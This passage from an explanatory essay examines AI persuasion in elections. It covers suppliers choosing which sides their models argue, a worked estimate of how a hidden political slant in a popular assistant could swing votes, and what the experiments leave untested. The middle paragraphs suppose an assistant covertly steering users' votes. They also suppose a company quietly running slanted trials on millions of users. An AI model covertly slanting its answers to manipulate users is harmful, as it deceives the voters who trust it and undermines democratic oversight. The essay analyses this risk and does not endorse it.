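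Even with equal access to the models, power can remain with the companies that supply them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could decide which positions its model will argue for. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, in 2025, the models never refused to argue their assigned side, whether for tuition benefits for immigrants or against a higher minimum wage. A supplier could make its model refuse to argue for one side, but this would be fairly easy to detect because the disadvantaged campaign would see the refusals.

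An assistant with a hidden slant would face less resistance. Suppose that in a state with 3 million voters, 8% ask chatbots about the election, half of those use the same assistant, and its slant changes one vote in 100, a quarter of the rate for open persuasion in the American experiment. The slant would change 1,200 votes and shift the margin by 2,400, about five times what the texting campaign achieved. If half of all voters asked chatbots, the margin would shift by 15,000, enough to have reversed the result in Georgia. Little of the effect would fade if people asked just before voting. The other party would not know there was anything to respond to, and the company could do the same at every election.

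Nobody has measured the figure of one in 100, and it could be far too high. People can ask a second assistant, and Grok's cruder biases became public within days. A slant too small to notice may also be too small to change many votes.

The experiments do not fully test either situation. In most of them, one persuader makes its case and no rival responds. Even in the contest between AI and the debaters, each conversation presented only one side. A test of rivalry would have two chatbots argue with the same voter, either together or a week apart. The studies of search summaries, writing suggestions and defence spending come closer to testing the hidden slant, but they used short tasks, whereas people may consult the same assistant every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. The effects might accumulate, or people might stop responding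 once they have heard an assistant's best arguments.

An outside team could run a months-long trial by paying volunteers to use a slightly slanted assistant, but it would have to deceive them about politics throughout. An AI company could run such a trial on millions of users by changing a few lines of the assistant's instructions.
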